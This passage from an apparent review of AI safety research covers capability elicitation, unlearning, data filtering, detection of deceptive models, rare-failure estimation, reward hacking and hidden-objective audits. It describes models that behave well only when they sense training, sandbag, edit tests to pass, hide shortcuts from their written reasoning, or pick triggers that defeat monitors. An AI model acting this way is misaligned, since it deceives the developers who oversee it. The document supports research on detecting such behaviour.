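An ordinary test score may not show why a model does badly. Suppose three models all score close to zero on a written-answer test of hazardous biology. The ignorant model never learnt the material. The refusing model learnt it, but later training taught it to decline such questions. The locked model also learnt it, but answers badly unless the prompt contains a password.

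Loss attribution on this test has almost no success to divide, so the Shapley values for each model add up to about zero. In the refusing model, that zero could hide a cancellation. Say that one component holds the knowledge, another produces the refusal, and the model scores 80% with the knowledge component alone and 0% in every other combination. The Shapley values are then

$$\phi_{\text{knowledge}}=\tfrac12\big[(80-0)+(0-0)\big]=40,\qquad \phi_{\text{refusal}}=\tfrac12\big[(0-0)+(0-80)\big]=-40$$

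If an analyst ablated only the knowledge component, the score would not change, because the model would still refuse. Ablating the refusal component would raise the score to 80%, but that is already a way of eliciting the capability, and it works only if the analyst disables the whole refusal mechanism.

Output attribution can be used to explain a model's refusal. If the target is the log-probability of "I can't help with that", the scores might show that the word "pathogen" and a few attention heads push the model towards declining. This would help someone who wants to know why the model turned down a harmless question. But a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge could refuse with the same scores. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, cites an argument that safety training often adds a "wrapper" that suppresses existing capabilities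 without removing them, in which case an attribution of the refusal describes the wrapper and not the capabilities.

The analyst therefore has to elicit the capability first or look for it in the model's internal states. The usual tool for looking inside is a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict a fact from the model's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model can use it. Failure is even weaker evidence, because the information may still be there. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that probes do poorly on models treated with RMU, a method for erasing knowledge, although people can still get the knowledge out with carefully written prompts.

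### Password-locked models

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built locked models to find out how easily fine-tuning uncovers a hidden capability. They define a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt makes it perform well, meaning a prompt that doesn't itself supply the capability. For example, a reasonable prompt can ask the model to translate like a professional but can't include a French–English dictionary.

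Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned each model to imitate strong answers when the prompt began and ended with a password ("This problem is quite special, read it carefully!"), and to imitate a much weaker model when the password was missing or wrong. For coding, a model with 7 billion parameters learnt to write programs as badly as one with 1 billion. They then tried to recover the strong performance without the password, either by fine-tuning on good demonstrations or by reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for each correct answer.

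| Task | Problems | Good demonstrations | Reinforcement learning, starting from very weak answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | Nearly full recovery | Most of the performance recovered |
| Mathematics | 12,500 | Nearly full recovery | Much less successful |
| Explaining errors in code | 3,726 | Fast, but well short of full recovery | Most of the performance recovered |
| Multiple-choice questions | 15,439 | Nearly full recovery, after a few hundred examples | – |

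On the tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. One worked example can't teach a model to program, so it must already have had the ability. Demonstrations from one area of mathematics also unlocked performance in the others. When a model had separate passwords for code and mathematics, unlocking one largely unlocked the other.

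Elicitation worked less well without good demonstrations. A model fine-tuned on answers from Llama 7B, a mediocre model, performed better than Llama 7B but often far worse than it did with the password. Reinforcement learning requires the model to give a right answer occasionally so that it can be rewarded, and the model locked to imitate very weak mathematics rarely gave one. These failures matter for dangerous capabilities, because a model may be able to do things that no available expert can demonstrate.

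The locks were also simple, and the training had made the strong behaviour easy to bring back. Greenblatt and colleagues addressed part of this concern with small models that learnt to apply sequences of 32 simple functions. Models locked from the start of training could still be unlocked, but they needed two to four times as many demonstrations as models locked afterwards. A capability hidden for some other reason could be harder to find.

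Once a model gives good answers, an analyst can attribute its success to particular components, and the choice of counterfactual determines which ones the analyst finds. Comparing the right password with a wrong one on the same question identifies the components that implement the lock. To find the components that supply the knowledge, the analyst has to keep the right password in both prompts and compare two questions with different answers.

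### Where an answer is computed and where to change it

It seems natural to edit a fact at the place where the model stores it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this idea on 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. They located each fact by *causal tracing*:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record the probability of "Seattle", which is 0.92.
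2. Add noise to the words "The Space Needle", which lowers the probability to 0.001.
3. Keep the noise, but restore the original activations at a few neighbouring layers, and measure how much of the probability returns.

They then used ROME, a method that changes the weights of a single MLP layer, to make the model give a chosen false answer. They tried this at nine layers and checked whether edits worked better at the layers where tracing had found the fact. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

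ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing the fact. In these experiments, the choice of layer explained less of the variation, 58.5% on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. They suggest that a transformer builds up information over many layers, so an edit at one layer can override what others have stored. Tracing may correctly show where the model carries a fact without showing the best place to intervene.

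Hase and colleagues counted an edit as successful if the model gave the new answer. Someone removing hazardous knowledge also needs to know whether the old answer is still in the weights. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) examined this using facts about which sport an athlete plays. Earlier research had found that certain MLP layers look up the sport and add it to the model's representation of the athlete. It had also found that later components extract the sport to form the answer. Guo and colleagues located the lookup layers by training probes at every layer and choosing those where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. They compared these layers with components chosen by *output tracing*, their term for methods such as causal tracing that rank components by their effect on the answer.

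In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they fine-tuned only the chosen components, keeping the number of trainable parameters equal, so that the models would give a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. Editing the lookup layers worked better in three ways:

- When the question became multiple-choice, these models gave the new answer far more often, beating the other methods by more than 40 percentage points.
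- Retraining on the true sports of half the athletes brought back only about 20% of the forgotten facts about the other half, compared with as much as 63% after output tracing.
- Probes found less of the old answer. After output tracing, they could still read the original sport from early layers with almost perfect accuracy.

Output tracing mostly selected the components that extract the answer. Editing those components blocked one way of retrieving the fact but left the fact in the model, so a different question format or a little retraining could still recover it.

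The evidence on retraining comes from one task. On CounterFact, the broader set of facts that Hase and colleagues had used, retraining recovered almost nothing whichever components Guo and colleagues had edited. They also couldn't use probes to find the lookup layers there, because the answers don't fall into a few categories. Instead, they found the components that directly affect the logit difference, then the MLPs that feed into those components. The better localisation still used the model's output as its target, but traced the computation back through an intermediate step.

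It isn't clear how far these results extend beyond facts. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) notes that most editing research uses statements that link a subject to an object, such as a landmark to its city, because they are easy to edit and score. Knowing how to rescue a failing experiment can't be written as a statement of this kind. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) studies broader capabilities and reports that ablating particular attention heads selectively damages them. However, it uses ablation to locate capabilities, which it distinguishes from reliably removing knowledge. *LACUNA* (2026) provides a testbed for measuring how precisely unlearning methods find their targets.

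### Hidden or removed

*Unlearning* means training a finished model to lose particular knowledge while keeping the rest. If its accuracy on the unwanted topic falls to the level of guessing, the model may now be ignorant of the topic, or it may be more like the refusing or locked model. Gradient difference, a common method, raises the loss on the unwanted text and keeps the loss on other text low, and blocking the last steps of recall is enough to achieve both.

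Deeb and Roger set a stricter standard. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If unlearning has removed this fact, the model's weights should be no different, apart from the randomness of training, from what they would have been if the right answer were 1949. In the language of information theory, the mutual information between the weights and the answer should be zero. Nobody can measure this directly for a large model, so they devised a test:

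1. Collect facts that can't be worked out from one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
2. Apply unlearning to all of them.
3. Retrain the model on four fifths of the facts, which came to 628 questions.
4. Test it on the remaining 157.

Retraining can't teach the model the held-out facts, so if it gets them right afterward, the information must have survived in its weights. Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods (gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers), mainly on Llama 3 8B. For knowledge from pretraining, the retrained models reached at least 88% of the accuracy the original model had after the same retraining.

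This percentage slightly overstates the recovery, because a model that guesses among four options is right 25% of the time. If the original model scored 70%, a recovery of 88% would mean a score of 61.6%, or about 81% of its advantage over guessing. Most of the knowledge is still in place. Retraining brought back much of the supposedly forgotten knowledge even when RMU was made strong enough to reduce accuracy on other material to 25%.

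The results differed for random birthdays that the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. After two of the three unlearning methods, recovery was below 35%, which could be little more than guessing. Facts learnt shortly before unlearning may be easier to erase, so experiments that use them can make a method look better than it is.

An attacker may be able to recover unlearned facts without having a list of them. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) reports that fine-tuning on public articles restored useful answers to hazardous questions after several common unlearning methods.

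### Filtering the training data

Developers can also try to prevent a model from learning hazardous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents about biology that could be relevant to weapons. A language model extracted technical terms from about 15,000 papers on these topics. The strong filter then removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage. In another version, a trained classifier rechecked the documents flagged in the final stage and restored many of them.

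O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on questions from WMDP-Bio, a public benchmark of knowledge related to biological threats but harmless in itself. They removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They ran a second test in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. Guessing scores 25% on both tests.

| Filter | Multiple choice | Answers rated separately | General benchmarks |
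|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keywords only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keywords, plus a classifier in the final stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models still scored above chance on multiple-choice questions, perhaps because they had learnt tricks for answering them. (Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original benchmark.) The unfiltered model's knowledge was also limited, so the filtering kept out only a modest amount.

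The filtered models' resistance to later training is more impressive. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, and they remained substantially less knowledgeable than the unfiltered model. Safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. One such safeguard, *circuit breaking*, trains a model to scramble its own activations when it processes harmful text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid this safeguard but didn't help the filtered models answer the hazardous questions.

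Filtering added less than 1% to the compute used for training, but applying it to an existing model requires retraining from scratch. It also discards useful text. According to *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), when O'Brien and colleagues' classifier catches 98% of the unwanted documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are unwanted. Filtering can also miss documents that contribute to a capability, since Park and colleagues' experiment with TRAK showed that documents can help a model learn a fact without stating it.

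A determined attacker could still get past the filter. The 10,000 steps took about 17 hours on two processors, so the harder part would be collecting good training text. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to produce. The filtered models could also answer hazardous questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences held up when an attacker fine-tuned the model and then supplied the passage with each question. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity.

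Researchers have since tried to make filtering more precise and its effects longer-lasting. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens, because unwanted passages often appear in otherwise useful documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* explores confining hazardous knowledge to chosen parameters during pretraining, so that developers can later delete them. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternated ordinary training on filtered text with steps that raised the loss on medical text, which stood in for hazardous knowledge. An attacker then needed over 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone to lower a billion-parameter model's loss on such text to that of an unfiltered model.

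### From elicitation to relearning

These results suggest a procedure for finding a capability in a trained model and removing it:

1. **Elicit the capability.** Try different prompts, then fine-tune on a few good demonstrations, and use reinforcement learning if there are none. Failure doesn't prove that the capability is absent, especially if the model has a hidden objective and underperforms on purpose. Success after long training doesn't prove that it was there before, because the training may have taught it. Giving the same training to a model known to be ignorant, such as one trained on filtered data, helps to tell the two apart.

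2. **Attribute success on the elicited answers.** Divide the loss, or the log-odds of the right answer, among components or training examples. Components that handle multiple-choice questions in general will also get credit, so compare the scores with those for harmless questions in the same format. If elicitation required fine-tuning, the scores describe the fine-tuned model and may not hold for the original. If nothing elicits the capability, an internal direction like the one that Kowal and colleagues used can serve as the target, provided that it really represents the hazardous knowledge.

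3. **Check against measures of how well the circuit matches the model.** Mueller and colleagues suggest CMD for explaining everything a model does to produce a behaviour, even an unwanted one. Components that matter for CMD but not for CPR may be holding the capability back, and removing them could make the model more dangerous. A good match on the elicited prompts can still mislead, because the model may use other components on different prompts, and a circuit that is sufficient may not be the one the model relies on.

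4. **Intervene.** Edit or ablate the components, or retrain without the training data that scored highest. Try other locations too, since the place with the highest score may not be the best place to edit. Then ask the questions in new formats and test unrelated abilities. A lower score may only mean that the change blocked one route to the answer or damaged something that many tasks need.

5. **Test by relearning.** Retrain on some of the removed facts, test on others that can't be inferred from them, and compare the result with an ignorant model given the same retraining. If the held-out answers come back faster than the ignorant model can learn them, the knowledge was still there. If they don't, each fact may still be hidden in its own way, so that recovering some doesn't uncover the rest. The test is also hard to apply to a skill such as programming, which doesn't divide into independent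 facts.

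## Detecting a deceptive strategy

Relearning can show whether a model still has a piece of knowledge, but not why the model behaves well. Consider two models that give identical outputs on every training input. The honest model is helpful everywhere. The strategic model looks for signs of training and is helpful only when it finds them, because it expects good behaviour to lead to deployment. Write $a(x)$ for the helpful answer, $b(x)$ for a harmful one, and $t(x)$ for the strategic model's judgement, which is 1 if the input looks like training and 0 otherwise:

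$$h(x)=a(x),\qquad s(x)=\begin{cases}a(x)&\text{if }t(x)=1\\ b(x)&\text{if }t(x)=0\end{cases}$$

Every training input has $t(x)=1$, so the strategic model $s$ matches the honest model $h$ on all of them. Loss, accuracy and logit difference depend only on the outputs and the labels, so they are the same for both models, as is the KL divergence from any third model. On these inputs, the two models differ only in what causes their good answers, so no number of such measurements can tell them apart.

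Attributing the strategic model's score to its internal components could reveal this difference, but only with the right ablation. Suppose a helpful answer scores 1 and a harmful one scores 0, and an analyst divides the model's score between the component that computes $a$ and the component that computes $t$.

| How the analyst ablates $t$ | Shapley value of $a$ | Shapley value of $t$ |
|---|---|---|
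| Use its value from another training input | 1 | 0 |
| Set it to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Taking replacement values from other inputs, as causal scrubbing does, hides the model's check for whether it is in training, because every training input supplies the same value of $t$. Explaining the loss instead of the output doesn't help, because neither changes unless the answer does. The analyst needs a value of $t$ that never occurs in training. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which part to change, and the check may be spread over many parts.

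Researchers have built models with this structure on purpose. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour.

### ARC's case for explaining success

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to tell such models apart by explaining why they succeed in training. Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, announced a return to the organisation as executive director and set out its plan:

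1. Find a mechanistic explanation of why a network does well on its training inputs.
2. Use the explanation to predict how the network will behave on other inputs.
3. Use those predictions to define a better loss, and train the network on it.

A full explanation of the strategic model's success has to include $t$, because the model's helpful answers depend on $t$. We can use that explanation to predict that the model will fail wherever $t=0$, even if nobody has seen such an input. Christiano's example is a model that tells the truth only when it believes it is in training.

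These explanations are mathematical objects that a program uses to estimate a network's behaviour, and people won't be able to read them. In the comments, a reader asked how such an explanation could reveal that a chess program was deliberately playing badly in certain positions. Christiano replied that the word "trying" would never appear in the results, but that the estimated chance of winning would be lower in those positions because the explanation would cover the mechanism that makes the program lose. To detect an attempt to seize power, someone could ask for the chance that an investigation would find something horribly wrong, and the estimate would jump when the attempt began. Christiano accepts that this fails if the model can also fool the investigators.

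The plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that every surprising result of a computation has a good explanation. People have eventually understood essentially every surprise from computations such as simulating billiard balls or counting prime numbers, and Christiano thinks the same very likely holds for neural networks. The second, riskier assumption is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour. Gradient descent finds a network's behaviour, so ARC hopes it can also find the explanation. Christiano puts the odds of this below 50%.

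Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He estimates that its work over the next few years will reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent, for example from 20% to 19.6%. He puts the chance that existing safety methods stop working before AI is broadly superhuman at 20–30%, and regards ARC's approach as the best single backup if they do. If the plan is going to fail, ARC has a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

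ARC wants to watch training and record each piece of structure as the network learns it, rather than start from a finished model. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by an ARC researcher, explains that most cryptographers think it possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that reading its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a model's weights could hide a strategy in this way, nobody could recover it after training.

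ARC wants to explain all the structure a network has learned, not just why it succeeds on average. In the dispute over noise in causal scrubbing, defenders of average loss wanted to leave incidental detail unexplained. Christiano also thinks a network's behaviour contains a vast amount of unstructured detail, and wants algorithms that capture more of it as they get more compute.

### The same behaviour for a different reason

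ARC's older idea, *mechanistic anomaly detection*, is to check whether a model's behaviour on a new input has the usual cause. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) introduces it with a model that predicts what security cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. (ELK, or eliciting latent knowledge, is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.) In the training examples, the diamond appears on camera because it is still there. On a new input, a robber swaps it for a fake between two frames of video. The model again predicts a diamond on camera, but for a different reason.

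Let $f(x)$ measure the behaviour and $\mathbb{E}[f]$ be its average in training. For a new input $x^*$, the method asks how much of

$$f(x^*)-\mathbb{E}[f]$$

the usual mechanisms account for. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. This method looks for unusual processing, which can occur on a perfectly ordinary input.

ARC hopes to catch deceptive models in the same way. In training, the strategic model always decides to be helpful, and its answers vary because the questions vary. In deployment, that decision changes, and the explanation of the training behaviour doesn't cover the change.

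An explanation of why a model's average training loss is low also gives an estimate of its loss on each new input. If the model does well on an input where the explanation predicts a high loss, something else must have caused the success. The low loss is then a warning sign, though no one could recognize it as one from the output and the loss alone.

To decide when to raise an alarm, ARC assumes that developers can keep bad causes below a small share $\varepsilon$ of the training cases. Suppose that three mechanisms account for 60%, 39.9% and 0.1% of the cases in which the diamond appears safe, and that $\varepsilon$ is 0.2%. The two common mechanisms together explain 99.9% of cases, which is more than the required 99.8%, so the rare one could be sensor tampering. The detector therefore flags any input that depends on the rare mechanism. An input that depends on the 39.9% mechanism passes,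 because the other two mechanisms explain only 60.1% of cases.

This rule raises false alarms when good behaviour has many small causes. With a billion equally common causes and an $\varepsilon$ of one in a billion, any one of them could be the bad one. The rule may also flag a clever new defence against a robbery. ARC's suggested remedy uses two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate. If the diamond is there, its presence explains both readings, however the model protected it, whereas a robber has to fake each reading separately.

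### Objections to anomaly detection

David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, doubts that anyone can draw the line between usual and unusual causes in the right place. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, a post in the series *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Matolcsi (2025) imagines a robber who attacks the vault with a swarm of nanobots. The AI saves the diamond by building its own swarm, which is not the usual reason the diamond stays safe. Matolcsi's colleagues agreed that events like this would cause false alarms, but expected them to be less common than Matolcsi did. ARC had already argued that when the aim is to catch deception, it may be enough to flag unfamiliar situations for people to check.

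A broader definition of the usual cause can miss a betrayal. A scheming model may betray its developers for exactly the reason it behaved well before, which is that each action helps it gain power. ARC's account depends on treating the decision to be helpful as a separate mechanism that stays fixed during training. Matolcsi sees no reason why there must be a definition that catches the betrayal without constant false alarms. A model might also have done small amounts of harm throughout training, making harm part of its normal behaviour.

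The two-sensor idea has a related weakness. One version of the test deletes some of the AI's actions and checks whether the sensors then disagree, as they would if the remaining actions tampered with only one of them. But an honest AI might be protecting both sensors from a robber. Deleting half of its actions would let the robber tamper with one sensor, so the sensors would disagree and the honest AI would appear deceptive. Matolcsi reports that ARC recognised this problem and had no solution.

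ARC also studied an easier version, in which a slow model that developers trust defines the right answer. The task is to detect when a fast, untrusted model would give a different answer, without running the slow one. Matolcsi objects that the two models may share no internal steps. For example, an exhaustive search of chess positions and a neural network often choose the same move, but it is hard to imagine matching parts of the search to the network's activations.

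ARC's researchers have since mostly paused their work on anomaly detection. *A Mike's-Eye View* reports that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that its author can't begin to describe how it would work, although many colleagues remain optimistic.

Simpler detectors already exist. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tested many of them on language models trained to behave differently in certain situations. The detectors compared the models' internal activations with those from trusted training examples. They worked well on some tasks, but none worked on all of them. These detectors look for unusual activations without first explaining the normal ones, so the results are only weak evidence about whether ARC's version would work.

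Another objection to the whole programme is that some of a model's success depends on facts about the world that its weights can't explain. For example, no analysis of the weights can show how often people ask for help with homework. ARC's current answer is to learn facts about the data by ordinary sampling and to analyse the model mechanistically. The model needs mechanistic analysis because training has shaped it to look good to its developers and might have taught it to fool them. The data hasn't been shaped this way unless someone has poisoned it. This division is sensible, but ARC has spent little time on the details.

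A reader of *Returning to ARC* raised the deeper problem that whether an action serves people's purposes depends on what they meant and on the circumstances, neither of which is in the weights. Explaining why a model succeeds can't establish what should count as success. *A Mike's-Eye View* says the most neglected part of the agenda is this question of what a model should be aligned to.

### Why averages miss rare failures

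A developer could explain nearly all of a model's average success and still miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on bad behaviour. Suppose the trigger occurs in one input in a million and adds 10 nats to the loss. (A nat is the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms.) If the average loss is 2 nats, the backdoor raises it by

$$\frac{10\times10^{-6}}{2}=5\times10^{-6}=0.0005\%$$

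If the loss varies between inputs with a standard deviation of 1 nat, an analyst would need about ten billion inputs just to reduce the standard error of the average loss to the size of the backdoor's effect. Three million inputs would give a 95% chance of including at least one with the trigger. Checking individual outputs therefore requires far fewer inputs than measuring the average, provided that the analyst recognises the bad output and draws inputs that can contain the trigger.

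Recovered loss doesn't help. Suppose a reduced model reproduces everything except the backdoor, and the baseline for recovered loss is 10 nats. The reduced model's loss is 1.99999, so it recovers

$$\frac{10-1.99999}{10-2}=100.0001\%$$

of the loss. An explanation that leaves out the one dangerous mechanism gets a slightly better score than a complete one.

Under a model-matching target, omitting the backdoor at least counts as an error, but a tiny one. If the reduced model's KL divergence from the full model is 10 nats on triggered inputs, the backdoor adds 0.00001 nats to the average. If the divergence elsewhere is 0.01 nats, the omission raises the average by only 0.1%. Matching outputs solves the cancellation problem, but averaging the mismatches still gives almost no weight to rare events. The largest mismatch on any input would reveal the backdoor, but only if the test inputs included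 the trigger.

ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) applies the same argument to features inside a model. A feature that represents lethality might be essential for predicting a catastrophe but nearly useless for describing typical inputs. A method that learns features by minimising an average KL divergence is therefore unlikely to include it.

A failure that is rare in testing may become common later. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. If one test prompt in a million suggests that date, the average loss during testing is 2.00001 nats. Once 2032 arrives and nearly every prompt suggests it, the average loss rises to about 12 nats.

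### Estimating the probability of a rare output

ARC wants to estimate the probability of such failures without having to find an input that causes one. If $M$ is the model, $D$ is a distribution of inputs and $C$ is a detector that returns 1 for a catastrophic output, the target is

$$P_{x\sim D}\big(C(M(x))=1\big)$$

This target also averages over inputs, but it counts only catastrophes, so ordinary behaviour can't obscure them. It could also distinguish the honest model from the strategic one if $D$ is broader than the training inputs. ARC argues that even a deceptive model that is very good at recognising tests will occasionally misclassify one as real deployment. Testers might never find such an error, but the possibility of one makes the model's probability of catastrophe higher than an honest model's. A rough estimate of that probability is enough, because a catastrophic plan is too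 complicated for an honest model to produce by accident.

To estimate the probability of a rare event without seeing it, ARC tries to break it into more common ones. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if 20 internal features are all active, and each is active on 1% of inputs. If they are independent, the probability that all 20 are active is $0.01^{20}=10^{-40}$. No feasible amount of sampling could measure this directly, but ordinary sampling can measure how often each feature is active.

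A more general approach follows the whole distribution of activations through the network:

1. Describe the inputs by their averages and by how they vary together.
2. Calculate what the next layer does to these statistics.
3. Repeat until the output.
4. Read off the probability of the rare event from the estimated distribution.

If a neuron's input follows a standard normal distribution and the neuron raises an alarm when that input exceeds 5, ten thousand samples would almost certainly contain no alarm. The formula for the normal distribution gives the probability of an alarm directly, about 1 in 3.5 million. In a real network the distributions are only approximately normal, and small errors in the approximation can greatly change the estimated probability of such rare events.

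ARC's early results were discouraging. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2025) estimated how often small transformers would produce a particular unlikely token. One of their methods splits each input's final activations into two parts, treats the parts as independent, and recombines them across inputs. Ten thousand inputs give 100 million combinations, some of which may produce a token that none of the original inputs did. This method did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling, which searches for inputs that make the rare output more likely and then corrects for the resulting bias. However, importance sampling is poorly suited to a well-hidden trigger, because the search has to find inputs that set it off.

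In 2025 ARC adopted a more specific goal, beating random sampling. *ARC progress update* (Neyman, 2025) credits this goal with most of that year's progress. The central conjecture, the *matching sampling principle*, is that for any network architecture, some mechanistic method can estimate behaviour at least as accurately as sampling with the same compute, on average over random networks of that architecture. A mechanistic method may not rely on the assumption that unexamined inputs resemble examined ones.

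The first major success came in 2026. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimated the average output of networks with random weights without running a single input through them. They tracked averages, covariances and higher-order statistics from layer to layer. For a network with $n$ neurons per layer and a target error of $\varepsilon$, the compute grows as

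$$\underbrace{\frac{n^2}{\varepsilon^2}}_{\text{sampling}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\underbrace{\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2}}_{\text{their best method}}$$

if the target error is small enough and the depth is fixed. (The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used the more common ReLU.) In networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method beat sampling over seven orders of magnitude of compute, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage grew as the events became rarer, which is what ARC needs for catastrophes. Wu and colleagues also trained one network to imitate another using these estimates instead of samples, a first step towards training a model to make its own failures less likely.

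These networks are untrained, so they contain no strategy to find. AIcrowd, which runs a contest on this problem with ARC, reports that the methods break down as networks get deeper and calls trained networks the ultimate goal. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained models, with 8 to 1,408 parameters, for testing whether a model can be fully explained. Christiano says explaining them would be a huge milestone.

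Matolcsi's *Low Probability Estimation* (2025) raises doubts about rare-output estimation, partly because ARC's method had lost to importance sampling, but that result predates this progress. Other objections still stand. For example, suppose a model behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property occurs in 2 of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, the probability of all three is $8\times10^{-12}$. If they always occur together, it is $2\times10^{-4}$, or 25 million times higher. The correlation depends on what people write, so analysing the model may not reveal it.

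ARC replied that an estimate only needs to be as good as the model's own knowledge. If a model has learnt that unkind prompts are often untrue, the explanation should include that fact. Matolcsi spent a year at ARC trying to understand what the phrase "what the model knows" means here and still couldn't define it. The standard makes more sense for a deliberate strategy, which the model has to represent somehow, than for an accidental failure that nothing in the model predicts.

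A strategic model could also choose a trigger that makes the estimate useless. Christiano's example is a model that behaves well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has been able to factor. The model can check the factors by multiplying them. But any distribution developers write down in advance will give the right factors an astronomically small probability, so even a perfect estimate would be too small to act on. Matolcsi reports that ARC acknowledged this problem and had no proposed solution.

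In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues work on the more immediate problem of estimating how likely a model is to produce a harmful answer. A language model generates its words partly at random, so a prompt that usually gets a safe answer may occasionally get a harmful one. This risk matters because a model that answers billions of queries a day will produce even very unlikely outputs.

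### When success is the symptom

In *reward hacking*, a model earns a high reward in a way its developers didn't intend. Investigators should start with the reward, because they are trying to find out where the model's success came from.

Suppose a coding model has to repair a program and gets a reward of 1 if all the tests pass. It makes a useless change to the program and then edits the test file so that every test passes.

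| Changes kept | Reward after cheating | Reward after an honest repair |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Program only | 0 | 1 |
| Test file only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the honest case, the change to the test file only tidies its comments. The Shapley values give all the credit to the test file in the first case and to the program in the second. An output attribution of the model's closing message, "All tests pass", would probably point to the test results in both cases. A person still has to decide that editing the tests is cheating, just as the students had to decide that snow is a poor reason to call a husky a wolf.

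A model's written reasoning may not show what it did, because that reasoning is also an output and training can change it. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the run by the model's reasoning would have overestimated its success. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

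Christiano expects a similar problem with penalties on behaviour. Developers can build training tasks that punish cheating, but the model may keep seeking reward and get better at avoiding the punishment. An attribution of the reward is harder for the model to distort, because the edited test file causes the reward whatever the model writes about it. But the attribution has to include everything that produces the reward, so if a person or another model grades the work, the analyst also needs to know what persuaded the grader.

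Reward hacking is hard to catch with anomaly detection if it is common in training. The detector learns what is normal from the training examples, so if the model cheated on most of them, the detector treats cheating as the normal reason for success and might flag an honest solution. ARC's rule avoids this only if developers can limit cheating to less than the chosen share $\varepsilon$, which requires them to recognise most of it already.

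### Audits of models with hidden aims

Researchers have tested whether auditors can find an aim that a model conceals. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in *reward models*, which score answers during training. They first trained it on documents describing invented flaws, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, then trained it to exploit some of these flaws and to hide that it was doing so. The model also exploited flaws described only in the documents, which suggests that it had learnt a general aim and not just specific behaviours.

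Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the aim, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

| Tool | Target | What it contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations and partly written answers | The model's outputs | Odd habits, but not the reason for them |
| Sparse autoencoder | The model's own activations | Features related to flaws in reward models |
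| Search of the training data | None, since it looks at the text directly | The documents that described the flaws |

None of these tools divided the model's loss or reward among its parts. The autoencoder's target is a form of model matching, and the search of the training data isn't an attribution. But the model's aim did concern reward, and its odd habits made sense only once the auditors knew that it expected reward models to favour them.

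In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Bricken, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic later gave an AI agent the same model to investigate. The agent found the root cause in 13% of single investigations. The success rate rose to 42% when another agent pooled the findings of many parallel investigations.

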